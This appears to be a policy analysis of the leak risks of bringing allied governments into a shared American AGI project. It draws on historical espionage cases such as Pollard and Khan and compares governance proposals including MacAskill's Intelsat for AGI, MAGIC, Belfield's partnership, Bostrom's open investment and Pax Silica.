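Washington's refusal to share its technology with the Dutch also did nothing to motivate Khan. David Albright's history of nuclear smuggling, in an extract published by Simon & Schuster, describes the identity crisis that Pakistan and Khan went through after Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971. If Washington had shared its technology, someone like Khan could have taken American designs instead of European ones from a Dutch subcontractor. Sharing would have reduced the risk only if it had come with tighter control of contractors, or if the Dutch had agreed to buy American fuel and do no enrichment work.

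### Jonathan Pollard and the intelligence that Israel did not get

The Jonathan Pollard case is the most direct test of the claim that withholding secrets from an ally makes it spy. Pollard, a US naval intelligence analyst, spied for Israel from June 1984 until his arrest in November 1985. He handed over about 800 classified documents and an estimated 1,500 intelligence summaries. He later said that Washington had been withholding information Israel needed.

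Some of the evidence supports him. The main source is the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a partly declassified damage assessment. Most of its findings on the damage itself are still redacted. Pollard told investigators that he attended a 1982 meeting where American and Israeli specialists exchanged intelligence, and that the Americans withheld information they were allowed to release. He also said the CIA once warned Israel of a coming terrorist attack but gave no details. He said he found that the attackers planned to use a truck with stolen French diplomatic plates and passed this on, and that the Israelis then stopped the attack.

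Israel's requests fit the same explanation, since they were roughly what a government would ask for if it mainly wanted to fill gaps in what its ally told it. Pollard's handlers put Arab and Pakistani nuclear programmes at the top of their list, followed by chemical and biological weapons and Soviet air defences and aircraft. His first handler told him that the material was much better than what Israel had. *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012) emphasises that the Israelis never showed interest in American military plans, capabilities or equipment.

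However, the CIA believed that Pollard had first considered spying in 1980 or 1981 at the latest, before the meeting he blamed. He had talked of moving to Israel since he was 12, and at university he boasted of working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In 1980 he also gave classified information to a South African attaché without permission, which had nothing to do with Israel's needs. The account of withheld intelligence comes largely from Pollard, whom the CIA considered prone to exaggeration.

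Israel also paid him $1,500 a month, later raised to $2,500, and promised another $30,000 a year in a Swiss bank account. He had been behind on his rent and on a loan of more than $4,000. Money does not seem to have been his first motive, but the payments would have made it harder for him to stop even if Washington had shared more intelligence with Israel.

More sharing would not have met all of Israel's requests either. Rafi Eitan, who ran the operation, wanted the names of Israelis who were giving information to the United States, which no American government would hand over. Pollard's regular handler signalled to him to ignore this request. The Israelis also asked more than once for a manual from the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, to help them listen to Soviet military communications in Damascus. The United States might have shared the results of such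 listening, but sharing the manual would have revealed how American codebreakers worked.

Israel was already partly an insider, because it exchanged intelligence with the United States and learned from the exchange what other intelligence existed. Partial inclusion may therefore create a motive to steal, since an ally that receives a summary knows there is a full report. An ally allowed to use an AGI model but not to see its weights would be in a similar position.

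According to Richelson, American officials worried that the Soviet Union could have got the documents from Israel through spies, since it had placed spies in the services of several other allies. Whether any of the documents reached Moscow is not publicly known. Pollard's lawyers argued in a memorandum to the court, *Pollard 2nd Memo*, that the government's case relied on phrases such as "may have" and "could have". Supporters who later published a text by one of his lawyers, Hibey's *Damage to the United States*, say that 13 years passed without one demonstrated example of harm. The lawyers' complaint is fair as far as the public evidence goes, but the supporters' claim proves little, because the government could have kept evidence of harm secret.

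Pollard's case also shows weaknesses in American vetting, and that an ally can get secrets without a partner's access by recruiting an American. In 1978 the CIA turned him down for a fellowship over drug use, but the Navy hired him the next year and gave him an interim top-secret clearance before finishing his background check. A psychologist later recommended keeping him away from sensitive work. He regained full access in 1982, and when he moved to a new unit in 1984, his file left out most of these problems. His courier card let him carry classified papers out of the building. His job was to study terrorism in North America and the Caribbean, but most of what he took was about the Middle East.

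### How common allied spying was

Pollard was not the only case of an ally spying on the United States. In *Economic Espionage* (1996), the US General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, described economic and technological spying by five American allies, which it identified only by letter.

| Ally | What US agencies reported | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | The most aggressive spying by any ally | Its own arms industry, and information to sell or trade to other countries |
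| B | A massive effort since the 1960s, including agents in three American computer and electronics firms | Self-sufficiency in weapons, and exports |
| C | Similar aims, but less active | Better weapons to use and export |
| D | Companies collected the information and the government received much of it | Commercial advantage |
| E | No known spying on the United States, but large-scale diversion of technology | Business interests that outweighed security rules |

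An earlier GAO statement with the same main title, *Economic Espionage*, named France and Israel in 1992, alongside the Soviet Union, as countries that had saved billions of dollars and many years of research by spying on the United States.

This gives some support to the claim that allies steal what they can't get openly, because the United States did not freely share its best weapons technology. But GAO also describes motives other than lack of access. Ally B wanted to make its own weapons and sell them abroad, which meant competing with American companies. A share in an American project would have given it the technology without ending that competition. Ally B also spied more as the Cold War wound down, because its intelligence services could move people from Soviet targets to economic ones. If the same holds for AGI, allies might spy less while they fear China and more once that fear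 fades, regardless of how much access Washington gives them.

Partnership could also make spying easier. A company from ally B owned an American firm with classified defence contracts while it was receiving stolen American technology. According to a 1996 statement to Congress, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, some friendly countries use their legitimate access to collect sensitive information more easily than America's traditional adversaries can.

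Ally E may be the most relevant to net leakage, although it was not known to have stolen anything. American officials feared that any technology that reached it would probably end up in countries the United States would not sell to. It had only a small staff to enforce industrial security, and business interests often prevailed when they conflicted with security rules. For an AGI project, a friendly government with weak controls could be a greater risk than one that spies aggressively but guards what it takes.

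### Weighing motive against opportunity

| Spy | Source of access | Who cleared the spy | Main motive | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British Mission at Los Alamos | Britain | Communism | Soviet Union |
| Nunn May | Anglo-Canadian laboratory | Britain | Communism | Soviet Union |
| Hall and Greenglass | American staff at Los Alamos | United States | Communism | Soviet Union |
| Khan | Dutch subcontractor | Netherlands | Pakistani nationalism | Pakistan, then Iran, Libya and North Korea |
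| Pollard | US Navy | United States | Loyalty to Israel, then also money | Israel |

Pollard's case is the only one in which an allied government stole from the United States, and the only one in which more sharing could plausibly have reduced the motive. In the other allied cases, the spies gained access through a shared programme, but their motive came from a third country. This suggests that admitting an ally reduces theft by its government more than it reduces leaks by the people who work for it. Admission also gives the ally more access. If that doubled the share of its spying attempts that succeeded, admission would have to halve the number of attempts just to leave the risk of theft unchanged, and any leaks to China by the ally's staff would add to the total risk.

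The cases can't show how large either effect is, because historians only know about spies who were caught or later identified. Hall's role did not become public until the 1990s. *The Viennese Connection*, by Andrew Brown, used declassified files to identify another atomic spy, the Austrian Engelbert Broda, decades after the war. Theft by allies is probably even easier to miss, because the victim is not looking for it. According to the CIA's assessment, Israel was not on the Attorney General's list of countries that received special attention from American counterintelligence, so American defences against Israeli spying were fairly weak.

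Measuring the effect of exclusion would also require counting the allies that were shut out and did not steal, and the partners whose staff did not leak, but nobody has a reliable list of either. Leaks can themselves cause exclusion, as Britain found after the arrests of Nunn May and Fuchs. If Washington drops partners after they leak, the remaining partners will look safer than partners generally are.

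Britain is the closest we have to a comparison between an ally inside a shared programme and one outside it, because it was in the American programme, then out, then in again from 1958. But British security changed in between, which makes the periods harder to compare. After the Fuchs case, the Attlee government had to convince Washington that it took security seriously, and it introduced much stricter vetting. This is one of the better historical arguments for including allies, because the hope of rejoining gave Britain a reason to protect its secrets better. A government that had given up on joining an American AGI project would not have that reason.

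### No known allied theft of frontier AI

There appears to be no documented case of an allied government stealing frontier AI secrets. The best-known accusations of distillation and trade-secret theft concern China. The closest allegation about an ally, against South Korea's SK Telecom, was of ties to China, not theft.

This is weak evidence that allies are not trying. Until June 2026 their companies could buy access to most leading models, so allies had less reason to steal them, and no national AGI project that could shut them out is publicly known to exist yet. Washington might also keep quiet about a theft by a friendly government. In 1996 the GAO told Congress that five allies posed an espionage or diversion risk but did not name them.

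## Proposals for bringing allies in under common security rules

Urenco's founding governments had common security rules and still lost centrifuge designs through a subcontractor, so a promise of good security would not be enough for a shared AGI project. Members would also have to settle who sees the secrets, who holds the weights, what each country gives up by joining and how to punish a country that breaks the rules. The main proposals differ most over how much of the project to put outside the United States. Putting data centres and keys abroad protects allies from an American takeover, but it also gives foreign spies more targets.

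### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan for Forethought is the most detailed proposal. It is modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let Washington run the project day to day, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought published the series unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it, and MacAskill is sure that many of his details are wrong.

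The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The five English-speaking countries already share secret intelligence, and the other four are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Other governments and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, which he wants to encourage. If China joined, it would own part of a project whose secrets it has a strong motive to steal, although it would not hold any part of the weights.

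The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the project's limits on training and do not attack its members. Later buyers could purchase the remaining 23%. Shareholders would have votes in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have none.

With 52% of the votes, Washington could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. They include choosing the company that builds the models, deploying a model, releasing weights and enforcing the rules. MacAskill's draft treaty omits the founder requirement, so the American share could be enough for these decisions too. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were excluded from the count, the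 United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own what they produced. MacAskill does not specify which governments could see the training methods. This makes the risk of leaks hard to estimate, because a spy could steal much less from a government that only votes on deployment than from one whose engineers work on training.

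Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval. Even with approval, they would have to accept oversight to confirm that the model was not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. The promise would also bind American companies, so Google and Meta would have to stop training frontier models unless the project hired them or gave permission. In return, members would get votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips.

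Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade. The draft has less detail on members that cheat, but enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States could use its votes to block any penalty against itself.

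Because allies could not outvote the United States, MacAskill proposes giving them physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If Washington built AGI and then tried to take full control, its partners could shut the data centres down. They would also hold part of what is needed to unlock the weights.

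### How a split key works, and where it fails

Cryptographers can encrypt the weights file and split the key so that any group of holders of a chosen size can rebuild it. If the founders instead cut the file itself into nine pieces, they would need all nine to use it, and one lost piece would lock everyone out.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. The person setting up the system picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each government one point on it. Britain gets (1, 10), Japan gets (2, 13) and Germany gets (3, 16). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One government alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For MacAskill's rule, the key would lie on a curve that takes six points to fix, and each of the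 nine founders would hold one point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer points than required give no information about the key.

This greatly reduces the risk from a careless member. If a spy has a 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, and the nine attempts are independent, the spy has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of collecting at least six. If every founder held a full copy of the weights instead, the spy would have a 61% chance of getting at least one.

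The rule also creates a problem for Washington, because any six founders could rebuild the key without the United States and any four could keep the model locked. An American negotiator would probably insist that the US share always be necessary, but that would protect the allies less if Washington wanted to keep the model from them.

MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". The main difficulty is that chips run a model by multiplying its input by the weights, so each data centre running the model has a usable copy in memory. A spy who gets into one of these buildings could steal that copy without the six shares. The weights change constantly during training, so the project's newest model would also be the hardest to protect this way.

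Some chips have a secure enclave, a protected area that decrypts data only inside the chip. Belfield wrote in 2024 that enclaves were common on ordinary chips but less common on the most advanced ones. Enclaves could stop a data centre's operator from copying the weights, though a state with physical control of the hardware might get around them. Cryptographers can also compute on encrypted data, but this is far too slow for a frontier model. A split key therefore protects backups and copies in transit well, but it does much less for a model in daily use, whose security depends more on how many sites run it than on how many founders hold a share of the key.

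### MAGIC, or one laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* is an earlier and stricter proposal. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis want a treaty that allows only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead it with an initial group of supporters.

The consortium's researchers would work at a single neutral site cut off from the internet. They would know only their own part of the work and would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Non-compete clauses would bar them from working on similar projects after they left. The clauses would keep a departing member's engineers from taking their skills to a project at home only if that country's courts enforced them. A government that had just left the treaty to build its own system would have little reason to want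 them enforced.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. The model weights would presumably stay at the site. Members would ban all other training above a computing threshold and share the benefits, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines. A country that refused to sign or broke the ban would lose access to AI chips, their designs and the equipment used to make them.

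They would limit the security risk of a large membership by letting many countries join the ban but far fewer people join the research. This would keep down q, the leak chance that each partner adds. But a government worried about American power might not accept a ban on its own programme in exchange for medicines and a share of the profits, especially if few of its own scientists could see inside the laboratory.

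*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. This is a poor example, because Fuchs and Hall passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. A better argument for a single site is that there are fewer buildings to guard.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield compares his partnership to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads it, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and allies including Britain, Canada and Norway share the costs. The partners are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

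His list of possible members includes France and Taiwan, which are not among MacAskill's founding members. The members would start with a pilot, buying the next generation of chips together and training one frontier model in the United States. If it went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for the next one. Washington could see how well its partners guarded a less dangerous model before sharing a more dangerous one.

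Belfield proposes two ways for partners to use the model. They could reach it over the internet, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country to adapt for local users. He compares the licensed version to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous.

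Licensing copies of the model to partners creates a much larger leak risk than giving them internet access. A careless partner with internet access mostly exposes the model's outputs, whereas licensing to eight partners could create eight more full sets of weights to steal. The uranium comparison makes licensing look safer than it is, because inspectors can find a missing fuel rod by counting, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

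Belfield would allow members to run their own projects, but chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. The partnership would pass older chips on to licensed users when the next generation arrived, so a member with a separate programme would fall behind for lack of hardware. Restricting access to chips is also the main punishment. Under a companion agreement, a state that rejected international safeguards could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Both measures depend on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power, which Belfield states as an assumption.

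### Bostrom's shares without secrets

Foreigners could also have a stake in AGI without a joint project. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that private companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world buy shares in those companies. He describes this as close to the present situation and does not have very high confidence in the proposal.

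In his example, anyone can buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or 1,000 votes each could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The host government, most likely the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. It would still regulate the company and could vet technical staff to prevent espionage.

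Shareholders would not need to see the weights or training methods, so adding a Japanese pension fund would hardly increase the chance of a leak. Putting the company's data centres abroad would add some risk, but Bostrom favours it as far as security allows because it makes expropriation harder. He also suggests that several governments could hold keys that together disable the hardware.

Bostrom's plan does not require an ally to give up its own frontier programme, so it has no penalty for starting one. He hopes that foreign owners will have less reason to join a risky race. That may be true of an investor who wants a share of the profits, but less so of a government that wants secure access to the model. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of powerful AI to other countries. Canada's cyber-defence agency would still have lost the model it was using in June 2026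 even if Canada had owned shares in Anthropic.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Unlike these proposals, Pax Silica already exists. The EU joined this American-led partnership on AI supply chains after the June cutoff. According to ITIF (2026), its founding declaration had seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. On November 15, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

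The full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains nothing that one signatory could enforce against another. The governments "affirm" that protecting sensitive technologies is a shared endeavour and "declare" a common understanding of what those technologies are. They reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each country with its own rules. The text has no minimum security standard, inspections or penalties. The older *Pax Silica Declaration* opens similarly, with governments affirming a shared commitment and recognising that reliable supply chains matter.

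The most useful part is the definition of sensitive technologies, which covers goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Weights and training methods seem to qualify, though neither appears in the text. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective of Pax Silica.

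The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with AI security and resilience. Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what the groups could achieve in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The security group could produce a common standard for protecting model weights, but the signatories have not promised one.

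For now, the binding rules are national laws. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, published in The Standard, reports that within a day of the declaration, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. The US did not need its partners' agreement to do this.

Signing the declaration gives a country no share in an AGI project, no weights and no guaranteed access to American models, and it doesn't require the country to give anything up. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Germany, Finland and the Netherlands among Pax Silica's members in June. In December all three helped to launch EFAI. Pax Silica may help its members stop smuggling and theft, but it doesn't test whether allies would stop building AI in exchange for a place in an American project.

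### Checking that members have no parallel programme

Common rules reduce net leakage only if members give up programmes that would have leaked, and other members need a way to check that they have. The usual approach is to track chips, since a frontier training run needs too many of them to hide easily. Belfield associates a run of 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations with a cluster of about a million Nvidia H100 chips drawing a gigawatt. He thinks a chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

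The methods below come from Belfield, and the right-hand column is inference. MAGIC's members would go further and require cloud companies to block any training run above the limit.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of advanced chips, with random audits | A large stock of chips with no declared purpose | Chips sold before the registry began |
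| Reports from cloud companies | Large training runs on rented computers | Runs on a government's own computers |
| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | A chip that is not where its owner claims | What the chip is computing |
| Limits on connecting chips | Unauthorised large clusters | Work that needs little communication between chips |
| Chips that start only when several parties approve | Unapproved training runs | Older chips without this feature |

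Some of these checks need not expose secrets. For example, an auditor could send a coded challenge to a random chip and learn only whether it was busy. The hardware features would take longer to introduce, because engineers still have to develop them and fit them to new generations of chips.

A computing limit would allow some parallel programmes to continue. EFAI may get 100 million GPU-hours a year. At about 400 trillion useful operations a second per processor, a reasonable figure for an H100, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about a seventh of MacAskill's limit. Germany and the Netherlands could therefore join his project and keep EFAI, which would make membership easier to accept. At present, EFAI would also have little worth stealing.

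That could change as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a run just below the limit in two years would match one using eight times the limit today. MacAskill says the limit might have to change, but the project would have to persuade members to accept a lower limit after they had built laboratories around the old one. Members that learned the project's methods might also improve faster than outsiders.

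Limiting only the most dangerous kinds of AI would require less of members. Another note in the Forethought series argues for restricting AI that can do AI research while encouraging uses such as forecasting, which could reduce the incentive to race. The author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. Such a restriction would also be harder to verify than a limit on computing power, because inspectors would have to examine what a model can do and might learn how its developers trained it.

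Chip monitoring would not catch an ally that stole the project's weights, because the ally would need only enough chips to run the model and could hide them in an ordinary data centre. A verified ban on large training runs therefore reduces the risk from programmes that allies build themselves, but not the risk from spying. The risk from spying depends on whether membership weakens allies' motive to steal, which inspections cannot verify.

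### The weakest member

Even if every member gave up its own programme, one careless government could cancel much of the gain. Suppose seven partners each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights over five years. The chance that at least one of them does is 3.4%. If an eighth partner has a 10% chance, the total rises to 13.1%. A common standard is useful only if the project checks compliance and is willing to cut off a partner that doesn't comply.

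Security rules would be easier to enforce under Belfield's pilot, because American agencies would run security at a site in the United States and could withdraw a partner's access. Under MacAskill's plan, a founder might host a data centre and hold a share of the key. Suspending that founder would require a two-thirds vote, possibly during a leak. Washington could reduce the risk by getting agreement in advance that a failed inspection automatically suspends access.

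Pax Silica shows how varied a wide membership can be. The Standard notes that Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore discussed practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. None of this is evidence of a leak, and the United States itself talks to China about AI safety. But a group suited to cooperation on minerals and ports may be the wrong one to trust with model weights.

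### Objections to a joint project

Allies have good reason to fear that Washington would defect, since a single letter cut them off in June 2026. MacAskill proposes kill switches and foreign data centres as safeguards, and Bostrom adds that governments could seize data centres on their own soil as a last resort. These measures might deter a takeover, but the American government could disable the switches in its own data centres before acting. If the partnership collapsed, net leakage could be worse than if it had never existed. Allies would leave with recent training knowledge, as Britain did in 1946, and perhaps with a usable copy of the model.

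Many critics would also expect a joint project to be slow. MacAskill concedes that bureaucracy could make it fall behind competitors or handle a dangerous system badly. His main reply is that the US government could make most decisions alone. He also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it has a big enough lead to pause when necessary. But deployment would still need a supermajority, and a larger lead would make the weights more valuable to a thief.

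The objection most relevant to leaks is that more sites are harder to defend. Belfield rejects a cluster spread over several countries partly because it would be less secure and harder to monitor. It would also be less efficient. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was split between sites. MacAskill accepts foreign sites because they protect allies against the United States. One compromise would be to train only in the United States and run slightly older models abroad. That would keep the newest weights away from foreign sites, but it would give allies less protection in the months after the United States built AGI, when they would need it most.

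Finally, admitting some allies leaves others outside. MacAskill's proposal would not make France a founder, although France has Mistral, helped to launch EFAI and once passed nuclear technology to Israel. Critics of Pax Silica complain that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. China is also recruiting. Its new organisation had 37 members by November, including Brazil and Indonesia, and China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported.

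MacAskill proposes paying outsiders for restraint and letting them buy equity. The payment might be too small to satisfy a country like France. If about 190 countries were in good standing, France's part of the reserved 10% would be roughly 0.07% of the equity. That could still be a lot of money if AGI transformed the economy, but it would give France almost no say in decisions. France could buy a larger stake, but this would not give it a founder's power to help block a major decision. Other outsiders may matter less, because most of them could not build a frontier system. Washington could therefore remove much of the risk by admitting the few allies that could build one, provided they were also good at keeping secrets.

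### What each design would change

The table applies the earlier formula to each design. The chance of a leak is p for the core project and q for each partner, and s, c and r are the chances that a parallel programme starts, becomes dangerous and leaks. The entries are inferences from the designs.

| Design | Core project (p) | Partners (n and q) | Parallel programmes (s, c and r) |
|---|---|---|---|
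| Intelsat for AGI | Lower if members pay for better security, higher with more sites | Eight partners; low q for stored weights, higher where the model runs | Lower s among members; the training limit holds down c at first |
| MAGIC | Lower with one isolated site, higher if staff come from many countries | Many members, but low q if few of them join the research | Lower s and c if major powers sign and enforce the ban |
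| Belfield, access over the internet | About the same as a closed American project | Low q, because the weights stay in the United States | Lower c through control of chips; lower s if allies trust Washington |
| Belfield, licensed copies | About the same | Higher q, with a full copy in each partner country | Lower c; s falls further because a copy is harder to withdraw |
| Open global investment | Little change, unless the company builds data centres abroad | q close to zero for shareholders | Slightly lower s; no direct change in c or r |
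| Pax Silica | Slightly lower if it makes supply chains safer | No added q, because members receive no project secrets | Little change in s or c; lower r if a working group sets a standard that members follow |
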